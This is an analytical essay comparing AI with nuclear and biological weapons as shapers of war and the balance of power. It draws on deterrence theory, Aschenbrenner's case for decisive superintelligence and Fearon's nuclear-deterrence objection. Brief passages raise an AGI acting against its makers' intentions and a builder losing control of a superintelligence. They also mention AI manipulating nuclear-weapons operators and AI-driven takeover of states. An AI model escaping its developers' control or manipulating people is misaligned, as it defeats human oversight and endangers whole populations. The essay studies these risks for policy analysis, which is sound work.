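# How AI compares with nuclear and biological weapons in shaping wars and the balance of power

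## What is being compared

Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) could each affect how wars end and how much power each state holds. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945; nine states now own them. Biological weapons, which are used to spread disease or poison, are older, and an international treaty prohibits them. AI is the newest of the three, but armed forces already use it to find targets and steer drones. Companies, mainly in the United States and China, are trying to build AI systems that could do most of the mental work people do.

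Security writers disagree about whether AI will change relations between states more or less than nuclear weapons did, or in a different way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. According to these works, both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and might do harm on a global scale. The works also describe large differences: AI is software and hard to inspect, private firms lead its development, and no event has changed opinion about AI as much as the bombing of Hiroshima changed opinion about nuclear technology.

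### Outcomes and levels of effect

The term "geopolitical outcome" here covers who wins a war and on what terms, who can coerce whom, which states are safe from attack, and how power is shared among them. *Strategy in War* (Biddle, 2007) gives examples from the two world wars. Military failure in the First World War destroyed the Ottoman, Austro-Hungarian, German and Russian empires. Victory in the Second made the United States and the Soviet Union superpowers. Britain won both wars but was left too exhausted to keep its economic dominance, so a state can win its wars and still lose power relative to other states.

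A technology can affect wars and the balance of power at four levels. The lowest is the single task, such as hitting a bridge or reading an intercepted message. The second is the campaign, a series of operations with a larger aim, such as taking a city or wearing down an air force. The third is the political result of the war, meaning who gives up what. The highest is the balance among states, including those that never fought. Armies usually divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels instead. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Politics, Strategy and Tactics* points out that this scheme has no political level, although soldiers in the early nineteenth century placed politics above the other levels.

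Suppose new software lets an air force hit a missile launcher five minutes after spotting it, instead of an hour. The air force now performs that task better. The faster strikes may also help the campaign if the enemy loses launchers faster than it can replace them. But if the enemy government fights on and concedes nothing, they have not changed the political result.

A weapon can affect the balance of power without being used in war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few historians would leave nuclear weapons out of an account of how the great powers have treated each other since. Effects on the balance of power can also differ in kind. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes AI that makes existing aircraft and businesses somewhat better from AI that changes how nations create power. Only competition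 over the first kind resembles an ordinary race to adopt a tool.

### Deterrence and compellence

Whether a successful campaign brings a political result usually depends on a decision by the losing side. Tami Davis Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military officers, distinguishes brute force from coercion. In brute force, one side takes what it wants and leaves the opponent no choice, as when an army occupies a country and replaces its government. In coercion, it threatens future pain to influence the opponent's choice.

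Coercion has two forms. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making action look too harmful to them or unlikely to succeed. Compellence means using threats to make an opponent do something or give something up. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the difference with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the decision to collide belongs to whoever comes along. A driver who wants to clear the road by threatening to ram the parked car has a harder job, because he must drive so fast that only the other driver can still prevent the crash.

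A state deters by marking a line, making known what will happen if anyone crosses it, and waiting. It can threaten punishment (retaliation that hurts) or denial (a defence that makes the attack fail). To compel an opponent, a state has to act first, set a deadline, and make clear how much it wants. It also has to convince the opponent that giving way will not just invite another demand. Deterrence also needs an assurance, but a simpler one, that the state will not carry out its threat if the opponent stays behind the line. The opponent can see that this promise is being kept as long as nobody shoots.

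Compellence often fails. Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and put its success rate at about 35 percent, according to Tami Davis Biddle. It can fail because the weaker side cares more about keeping what is in dispute than the stronger side cares about getting it. When the United States tried to coerce North Vietnam in the 1960s, the North Vietnamese made victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. A technology that makes it easier to inflict pain therefore may not make it easier to obtain concessions.

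### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of punishment. Its weak point is that an attacker might try to destroy the retaliatory weapons before anyone can launch them. Former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Carnegie Endowment researcher Sam Winter-Levy explained this logic in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

1. A considers striking first and aims at B's missiles, bombers and submarines.
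2. If enough of B's weapons would survive to devastate A in return, B has a second-strike capability.
3. A's leaders can foresee the retaliation, so a first strike looks suicidal and they hold back.
4. If A's forces could also survive a first strike by B, the same reasoning restrains B. This condition is mutual assured destruction.

In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defined "Assured Destruction" as the ability to destroy an enemy society "even after a surprise attack". An arsenal's ability to survive such an attack matters more than its size. A thousand missiles in the open might deter less than a few dozen that nobody can find, and governments have spent heavily on hiding and protecting theirs. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China put some of their missiles on trucks, and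 Britain relies on submarines alone.

Lalwani describes three ways to undermine a second strike. A state could destroy its opponent's whole arsenal in a disarming strike. It could disable nuclear command and control, meaning the people, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order the use of nuclear weapons. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Winter-Levy argues that as long as none of these works, disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is richer or better armed than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and which will run the greater risk.

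### A device, a disease and a general-purpose technology

Nuclear weapons differ in power and in how they reach the target, but they all have the same effect, an enormous explosion at a chosen place and time. Everyone involved knows roughly what a nuclear weapon will do, and that predictability is useful for making threats.

Biological weapons are much less predictable than nuclear weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes them in *What are Biological Weapons?* as generally having two parts, a disease-causing organism or toxin and a means of delivering it. Gregory Koblentz, in *Living Weapons*, traces their peculiarities to their being made of living things or derived from them. An organism that multiplies inside its victim can start an infection from a small dose, and the course of the infection depends on the victim's immune system. The engineering association IEEE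 notes in *Biological weapons* that illness appears only after an incubation period, so an attack may go unnoticed until patients fall sick. Some agents then spread from person to person, and UNODA stresses in its account of the Biological Weapons Convention that such diseases would not stop at national borders. Toxins do not multiply, and not every pathogen is contagious, so the dangers vary with the agent.

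A biological weapon takes days to act and may spread back across the frontier, so it is a poor means of stopping an armoured column. It is also poorly suited to compellence, which needs a deadline and a limit. Koblentz complained on the book site Rorotoko that the label "weapons of mass destruction" has hidden such differences by grouping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together.

AI is a technology that improves other tools, not a weapon in the sense that nuclear and biological weapons are. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI can direct a drone without a pilot, sort through video from a surveillance aircraft, or help a headquarters decide what to do next. Economists call such technologies general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines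 of Power*, draw three characteristics of them from the economic literature: they have great room for improvement, they have many different uses across many industries, and they bring the most benefit when other things change around them. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, saved little energy. The big gains came after they rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor.

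AI might improve the other two technologies in the comparison, which makes the comparison lopsided. It might help a navy detect the faint traces of a missile submarine, or help someone with little training produce a pathogen. If AI did expose a rival's submarines, this would matter so much only because both sides have nuclear missiles, so it would make little sense to attribute the effect to just one of the technologies.

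No one can count AI the way inspectors count warheads. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that rival governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI has shifted the balance of power between them.

### What people mean by AI

Many disputes about AI and war come from mixing three stages of the technology.

Military AI in use now is mostly software built for particular jobs, which it can do very well while being useless for anything else. An AI targeting system combines intelligence data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target without a pilot's signal.

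Today's frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, can write, program, reason about science and plan. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat these models separately from image recognition and targeting software, and think the general models may change security more. They add that the distinction is becoming less clear as general models take over work that once needed specialised ones.

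The remaining stage, not yet reached, is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Definitions vary somewhat. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that let each contributor choose a definition, reports that most combined human-level performance or better with a wide range of tasks and some autonomy. Writers mainly associate this stage with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely.

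Two claims about military AI that seem to conflict may both be right if they concern different stages of the technology. Horowitz, writing deliberately about narrow AI, suggested in 2018 that military uses of commercial AI might spread so quickly that no country would keep a lead for long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an influential essayist on superintelligence, wrote that "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). For the same reason, a drone that finds its way to a tank in Ukraine is evidence about terminal guidance, but very weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal.

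How well experience from current wars applies to later AI depends partly on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a future in which AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it from one in which its abilities jump. If AI improves gradually, that experience should remain a fair guide for some time. After a jump it might not, and nobody has shown which path to expect.

### Why the effect on a war is hard to measure

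Nobody can fight the war in Ukraine again without AI, so researchers cannot measure AI's effect there in the way a medical trial compares patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Historians of the atomic bomb face the same difficulty. Hatz reports from the works she reviewed that historians cannot directly observe what would otherwise have happened, and that the early nuclear age happened only once.

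Opponents also adapt. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara advised against one proposed deployment of missile defences because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by enlarging its offensive force, leaving the United States no less exposed to damage than before. A test of the interceptors alone would not have shown this. Similarly, Winter-Levy mentions that a navy whose submarines have become easier to hear can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

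Horowitz writes that the machine gun favoured the attacker when only one army had it. Once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped to produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. New weapons seldom arrive alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the stalemate was due to the gun and how much to the wire. Drones in Ukraine raise the same problem, since they came along with cheap cameras, satellite links and much improvised organisation.

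How a military organises around an invention can by itself decide whether the invention changes warfare. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy at first saw the planes as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare with much the same invention by using carriers as floating airfields.

Successful deterrence is also hard to identify, because nothing happens when it works. A lecture outline from UC San Diego's *Deterrence and Compellence* notes that it is easier to tell when compellence has worked, because the opponent visibly changes course, whereas an opponent who seems to have been deterred may never have planned to act. Fear of a technology can also have effects even if the technology does not work. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI,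 so a government might attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability it was nowhere near having.

AI's effect gets harder to measure at each level, from single tasks up to the balance of power. An army can fly similar drones with and without terminal guidance and compare how many hit. In a campaign, analysts have to separate the effect of the software from the effects of the weather, the shells and the commanders. To explain the political result, they must also know why a government gave in, and they may have to wait decades to judge the effect on the balance among states. The best evidence about AI in war is therefore about single tasks, even though most of the argument is about the balance of power.

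There are broadly four views on that argument. Some writers hold that a state with a large enough lead in advanced AI could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect the threat of nuclear retaliation to keep protecting nuclear-armed states, however good an attacker's AI becomes. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change military power more the way electricity did, gradually and through the armies and industries that learn to use it. A fourth view, which Fearon partly shares, is that the greater danger comes from biological weapons and other means of mass killing, which AI might bring within reach of small groups.

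## The view that advanced AI would outweigh nuclear weapons

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead in superintelligence could be enough to overpower even nuclear-armed states.

### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner's case has four steps.

1. AI automates research. A country with superintelligence would have billions of artificial scientists and engineers, each abler than the best human, working day and night.
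2. Military technology advances by decades within a few years, because some of that research goes into weapons.
3. Industry grows with it. Once robots can do physical work, factories can turn out more robots, which build more factories. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible.
4. The leader can overpower any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner conveys the pace by imagining the military progress of the twentieth century squeezed into less than ten years. An army that starts with horses and rifles has modern tanks a couple of years later, then supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, then stealth aircraft. If each year brings at least ten years of ordinary progress, a state two or three years behind in AI would fight with equipment 20 or 30 years out of date.

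He also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. The same arithmetic gives little support for this, since three months would be worth only two or three years of ordinary progress. He relies instead on the idea that roughly human-level AI and far superhuman AI may be only months apart. The first far superhuman system might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before its owner had deployed it widely.

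Industrial growth matters because a new weapon rarely decides a war in small numbers. Aschenbrenner describes millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He would defeat a nuclear arsenal in the same three ways that Nikita Lalwani describes: using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, using tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces and kill their commanders, and using cheap interceptors to stop any missiles that are launched. He adds that a superintelligence might also invent methods nobody has thought of.

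Aschenbrenner expects China to compete seriously with the United States for the lead, because China builds power plants much faster and could steal American algorithms. He has little hope of a treaty, since either side could break out of it and race for a permanent advantage.

Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow progress. But he thinks his argument doesn't depend on extraordinary breakthroughs, because a lead of a few decades in ordinary military technology has already proved decisive once.

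### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 war, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. By his account, it at least equalled the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery and had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner says 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and that the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He credits the coalition's guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

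Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, challenged this reading of the war long before anyone applied it to AI. He agreed that the result was extraordinary. By his figures, the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 Six-Day War. But he argued that technology alone could not have produced this result.

About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing, and many of their crews fought, especially those in the elite Republican Guard. The two US Marine divisions mostly used 1960s-era tanks without the Army's new sights, guns or armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army. Biddle also pointed to the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert. There, American units with the same modern tanks almost always lost mock battles to an opposing force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks the Republican Guard had.

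The Iraqis made mistakes that the opposing force in the desert did not. Biddle's main case is the Battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat plain, and American shells went through both the sand and the vehicles behind it. Iraqi outposts gave no warning. After weeks of air attacks, crews had learned to run for shelter when explosions began, so many tanks were probably empty in the first minutes. One American unit of nine tanks and twelve lighter vehicles hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

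Poor Iraqi soldiering does not explain the result by itself either. Earlier armies had fought about as badly and still inflicted heavier losses on their attackers. Biddle attributes the result to the interaction of technology and skill. Advanced weapons greatly increase the losses an opponent suffers from its mistakes, but they help much less against an opponent that makes few. The American guns could not penetrate enough earth to hit a properly dug-in tank, and thermal sights could not detect what lay below ground. Biddle thought coalition losses against a competent defence would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts, most of which were more than ten times the actual losses.

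Several analysts disputed this account in the same journal in 1997, and Biddle defended it. His later book *Military Power* generalises the point. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, the book puts "force employment", the way an army uses what it has, ahead of technology and numbers.

If Biddle is right, a technological lead of 20 or 30 years does not guarantee an easy victory, and Aschenbrenner cannot infer the effect of such a lead directly from the 1991 casualty figures. A weaker version of his analogy still holds. Biddle also found that the consequences of mistakes have become more severe as weapons have improved, so a superintelligent attacker might inflict heavy losses by exploiting small errors in forces that look competent today. It might also do much of the planning and coordination that Biddle counts as skill.

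A bigger problem for the analogy is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In a conventional war, an attacker can do very well by destroying only part of the enemy's forces. Before the ground war, bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks and less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's, and the coalition still won easily. A strike that left half of a large nuclear arsenal intact would be a catastrophe for the attacker. Aschenbrenner's second example has the same weakness. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent. If the remaining three had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed up to three cities.

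Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for twelve years after the war. The war is therefore good evidence that a technological lead can transform a campaign against the right opponent, but weaker evidence about how such a lead affects the political result.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect advanced AI to make "superweapons" possible. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They sort these weapons by their effect on the opponent's nuclear deterrent, a distinction that Aschenbrenner blurs.

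A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue opponents, but its nuclear-armed rivals could still retaliate. It might gain this dominance through, for example, a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe from retaliation, and its rivals would be at its mercy. It might get there by making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide, locating every mobile launcher, deceiving an enemy about what was happening, or building an impenetrable missile defence.

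The distinction depends on whether the victim can still launch nuclear weapons, not on how much damage the attack does. A cyberattack that shut down every power station in a country could kill a great many people, but it would remain subnuclear as long as that country's submarines could still fire their nuclear missiles. Subnuclear dominance over a nuclear power is therefore insecure, because the victim might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

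An AI advantage short of a strategic monopoly could still change world politics a great deal. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, and for those without a nuclear-armed protector, such an advantage might hardly differ from a monopoly. However, only a strategic monopoly would end the benefits that nuclear weapons give the states that own them.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a sole possessor of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But they are less confident than Aschenbrenner that anyone will reach that position, and they doubt that rivals would simply wait for it to happen. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar pressure to attack a leading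 AI project. Their proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, builds on this expectation.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

Two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, put the possibility of a sudden decisive weapon alongside four other dangers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper written with Joel Predd. The five problems are:

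- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon and reward it for moving first.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what national power is made of, and so redistribute it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act on its own in the world, against its makers' intentions.
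- **Instability.** The race for AGI, or mere beliefs about who is winning it, might set off a conflict.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding holes in computer defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. The idea is modelled on a disarming nuclear strike, but it would prevent retaliation by cyberattack, not by nuclear weapons, so on its own the weapon would fall under subnuclear dominance.

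A systemic shift does not depend on a single weapon. AGI might give an advantage to forces that hide or to those that search for them. It might favour a few precise weapons over a mass of cheap ones, or change whether armies do better with central command or with decisions left to local commanders. Mitre adds that, in past military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This implies that the state that builds AGI first may not gain the most from it, which is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's argument.

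Mitre has also warned that progress on one of the five problems may set back another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk. For example, a government that rushed to get a wonder weapon before its rival would probably make the race less stable.

### What the heads of AI companies say

Among the heads of the large AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come closest to Aschenbrenner's position, though with more doubt. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" under one state's military control. He thinks a war between that state and others with nothing like it would resemble a war between humans and mice. He says a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones might be an unbeatable army.

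He is not sure that nuclear deterrence would hold. AI might find ways to track submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He grants that all of this may be infeasible and that deterrence may survive. He argues for caution because the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, but he does not predict that it will fail.

Amodei also suggests that a state might get around nuclear deterrence without a disarming strike. It could use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over another state so gradually that a nuclear response would never make sense. Such a takeover would exploit a real gap in deterrence, because it would cross no visible line. However, Amodei gives no example of a country falling this way, and the idea requires propaganda to be very effective.

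By autumn he was arguing for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. He proposed first placing outside evaluators at AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

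Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI.

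Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of a technology newsletter, reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. The longer wait is in tension with Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead of months could be decisive. Waiting that long is a reasonable risk only if the democracies' lead is comfortably longer than the delay.

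*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Their support for a slower pace does not show that they share Amodei's view of nuclear deterrence. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. By contrast, *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril, as saying that the United States cannot slow down because a state that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. These men know the technology or its military uses well, but their companies also stand to gain if governments treat AI as the decisive instrument of power.

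### Where the objections strike

The automation of research is the step with the most evidence so far. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Critics mostly question how far this progress will extend beyond software. Software can be tested in seconds on the machine that wrote it, whereas an army has to build a new weapon, try it in the field, and learn to supply and repair it.

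Rapid invention may not quickly strengthen armed forces, because new technology can take a long time to adopt. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, contrasts the atomic bomb, whose effect everyone could see at once, with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that robots and AI workers would not require a whole society to retrain, the way electricity did. That may be right, but his claim about military power then depends on his claim about industrial growth.

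Bauschard calls Amodei's argument about China an "incomplete link chain" and objects to its industrial step. Someone has to find the minerals for the drones, produce the energy, build the factories and move the finished equipment to the war. One country might have the best model while another has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. An industrial explosion driven by robots would overcome much of this, but Aschenbrenner allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead. The factories would take years to build, so they can't support his suggestion that a lead of months might be enough.

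All the steps assume that the lead lasts. The Modern War Institute article predicts that advantages in finding and hiding weapons will be fleeting. Amodei and Brose expect advantages to last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures the American lead by computing power for AI, with the US having about nine times as much as China, and argues that this will matter more as AI does more of the work. If so, the order in which companies release their best models is a poor guide to who is ahead.

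James Fearon's objection from nuclear deterrence challenges only the final step of the argument. The Modern War Institute article supports the objection by arguing that AI would help countries hide their nuclear forces as well as find an enemy's. For instance, underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and forged images could corrupt an enemy's satellite pictures. Someone who accepts this objection can still accept the earlier steps, and would then expect subnuclear dominance without a strategic monopoly.

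Even a real monopoly would be hard to use if the rival did not know about it. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, but some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. No comparable test exists for superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute article. A threat works only if the opponent believes it, so the leader in AI might have to demonstrate its superiority before it could compel anyone. Doing so against a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the leader hoped to avoid.

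The argument also assumes that the state which builds a superintelligence will control it. Bauschard accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control and then treating it as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, since Amodei's sentence about military domination is explicitly about the case in which the Chinese projects avoid that danger. But any country could lose control of a superintelligence it built, a problem nuclear weapons never posed because a bomb has no aims of its own. An uncontrolled superintelligence might well outweigh nuclear weapons, but it would not give its builder a decisive strategic advantage.

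## The view that nuclear weapons would still limit what AI can achieve

Some scholars doubt that even a superintelligence could free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. They start from the nuclear revolution thesis, which holds that it is irrational to try to conquer a state with a secure nuclear arsenal, whatever the balance of other forces.

### The nuclear revolution

The core of the thesis is a point Schelling made in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Armies used to have to win before they could do the most harm to the enemy's people. In the First World War, German soldiers could not reach millions of French civilians until they had broken through the Allied lines. Bombers in the Second World War could fly over the front, but conventional bombs worked too slowly to decide the war in Europe. A nuclear missile can destroy a city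 while the army defending it is still intact, and even the side losing on the battlefield can fire one.

Schelling thought the speed of nuclear destruction was new, but not the amount. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he believed the United States could have exterminated its population with bombing, blockade and invasion. But that would have taken a long and deliberate campaign after the fighting was decided. Nuclear weapons can do it in hours and without a victory, so a country can now be destroyed even if it is winning the war.

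He added that this holds only if nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack. Two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. Similarly, if a surprise attack can destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, a country with its own may have a reason to attack first.

Robert Jervis gave the fullest version of the theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once two states each have a second-strike capability, neither can win an all-out war, because the loser can still destroy the winner's society. He expected such states to stay at peace, have few crises and find the status quo easy to maintain. He also expected the outcomes of their disputes to depend little on which side had the stronger forces. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Gavin introduces four scholars who reread Jervis's book 30 years later.

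Those outcomes would depend on resolve instead. Gavin describes a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Western troops could not have held it. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets to send a message to Soviet leaders, and plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Gavin warns that the Soviets might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war and fired everything they had. Contests of resolve can protect a weaker side, but they can also end in a catastrophe neither side wanted.

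Nina Tannenwald, a contributor to the roundtable, objects that governments have not behaved as if they believed Jervis. Nuclear powers have kept large conventional forces, pursued missile defences and sought nuclear superiority. Jervis thought they were still following ideas from before the nuclear age. His explanation means the theory can still be good advice, but it makes the theory less reliable for predicting what governments will do, and leaders with advanced AI might ignore the same advice. Tannenwald still credits the theory with one important success, which is that the Cold War never became open war between the superpowers. She thinks it matters even more that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

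Kenneth Waltz, another theorist of nuclear deterrence, went further than Jervis. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as writing that small conventional forces are as good as large ones because "large forces cannot be used against a nuclear power". The case against AI dominance does not depend on this sweeping claim.

### Fearon's argument about invasion and growth

James Fearon applied the thesis to AI in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so critics cannot answer him just by assuming a more advanced system. His central claim, which is fairly narrow, is that AGI will not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state.

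If a state with AGI invaded a nuclear-armed neighbour and its drone swarms won every battle, the invader's own cities would be no safer from nuclear attack than before. As its forces approached the capital, the defending government would have less and less to lose by firing its nuclear weapons. To invade safely, the attacker would first have to destroy nearly all of those weapons or be able to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both unlikely. He adds that a defender without AGI would still have many countermeasures, and that even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling in a bomb.

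His main example is North Korea. It has fewer than half as many people as South Korea, about a fourteenth as many as the United States and a fiftieth as many as China, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has failed to make the Kim government give up its nuclear programme.

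Fearon concludes that economic growth does not overcome nuclear deterrence either. In the past, a large economy paid for the soldiers, tanks and aircraft that decided whether a country could defend itself. Once a small country has a modest nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack, a rival can no longer conquer it by being richer. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Two economies that started out equal would take about 26 years to grow that far apart if one grew by 30 percent a year and the other stood still. Aschenbrenner thinks growth might reach several doublings a year, which would open such a gap within a few years. But an advantage of that size has so far not enabled the United States and South Korea to make North Korea submit.

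North Korea is good evidence that enormous wealth may not bring control over a small, hostile state, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason. The United States did not invade in the half-century between the Korean War armistice and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. During that time North Korea had an alliance with China and enough conventional firepower to devastate Seoul, a vulnerability that Fearon mentions in a note.

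In Gavin's roundtable, Charles Glaser also warns against extending Jervis's theory to small nuclear powers that cannot destroy their opponent's whole society. He thinks the United States might gain some bargaining advantage over North Korea from its much greater ability to inflict damage, though trying to use that advantage would be very risky. Fearon needs only the weaker assumption that conquering North Korea would not be worth losing even a few cities.

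To explain the change from a balance of power to a balance of resolve, Fearon compares earlier great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, in which the stronger wrestler can throw the weaker one even if he cares less about winning. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep raising the risk after it has lost on the battlefield, and it may well win if it cares more. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. AI could greatly increase a state's military strength without making it any more willing to lose a city.

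### Fearon's limits on any intelligence

Fearon complains that people who imagine superintelligence can always give it another power. If a state disconnects its nuclear command systems from outside networks, they can say the AI would brainwash the officers who run them. He compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If an AI could do anything, no defence policy would make sense, so he asks what even a superintelligence could not do.

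An AI could not break the laws of physics, for instance by travelling faster than light. It also could not predict a choice made at random in private. If a general flips a coin to choose between two lines of attack, the enemy's AI has no evidence of the choice until the order goes out. In principle the laws of mechanics determine how the coin lands, but the AI would not have the measurements needed to predict it.

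Missing information limits prediction more generally. Whether the United States and China go to war in 2028, or whether it rains in Beijing on a particular day far in the future, depends on a vast number of small interactions that nobody can observe, and a more intelligent AI would still lack that data.

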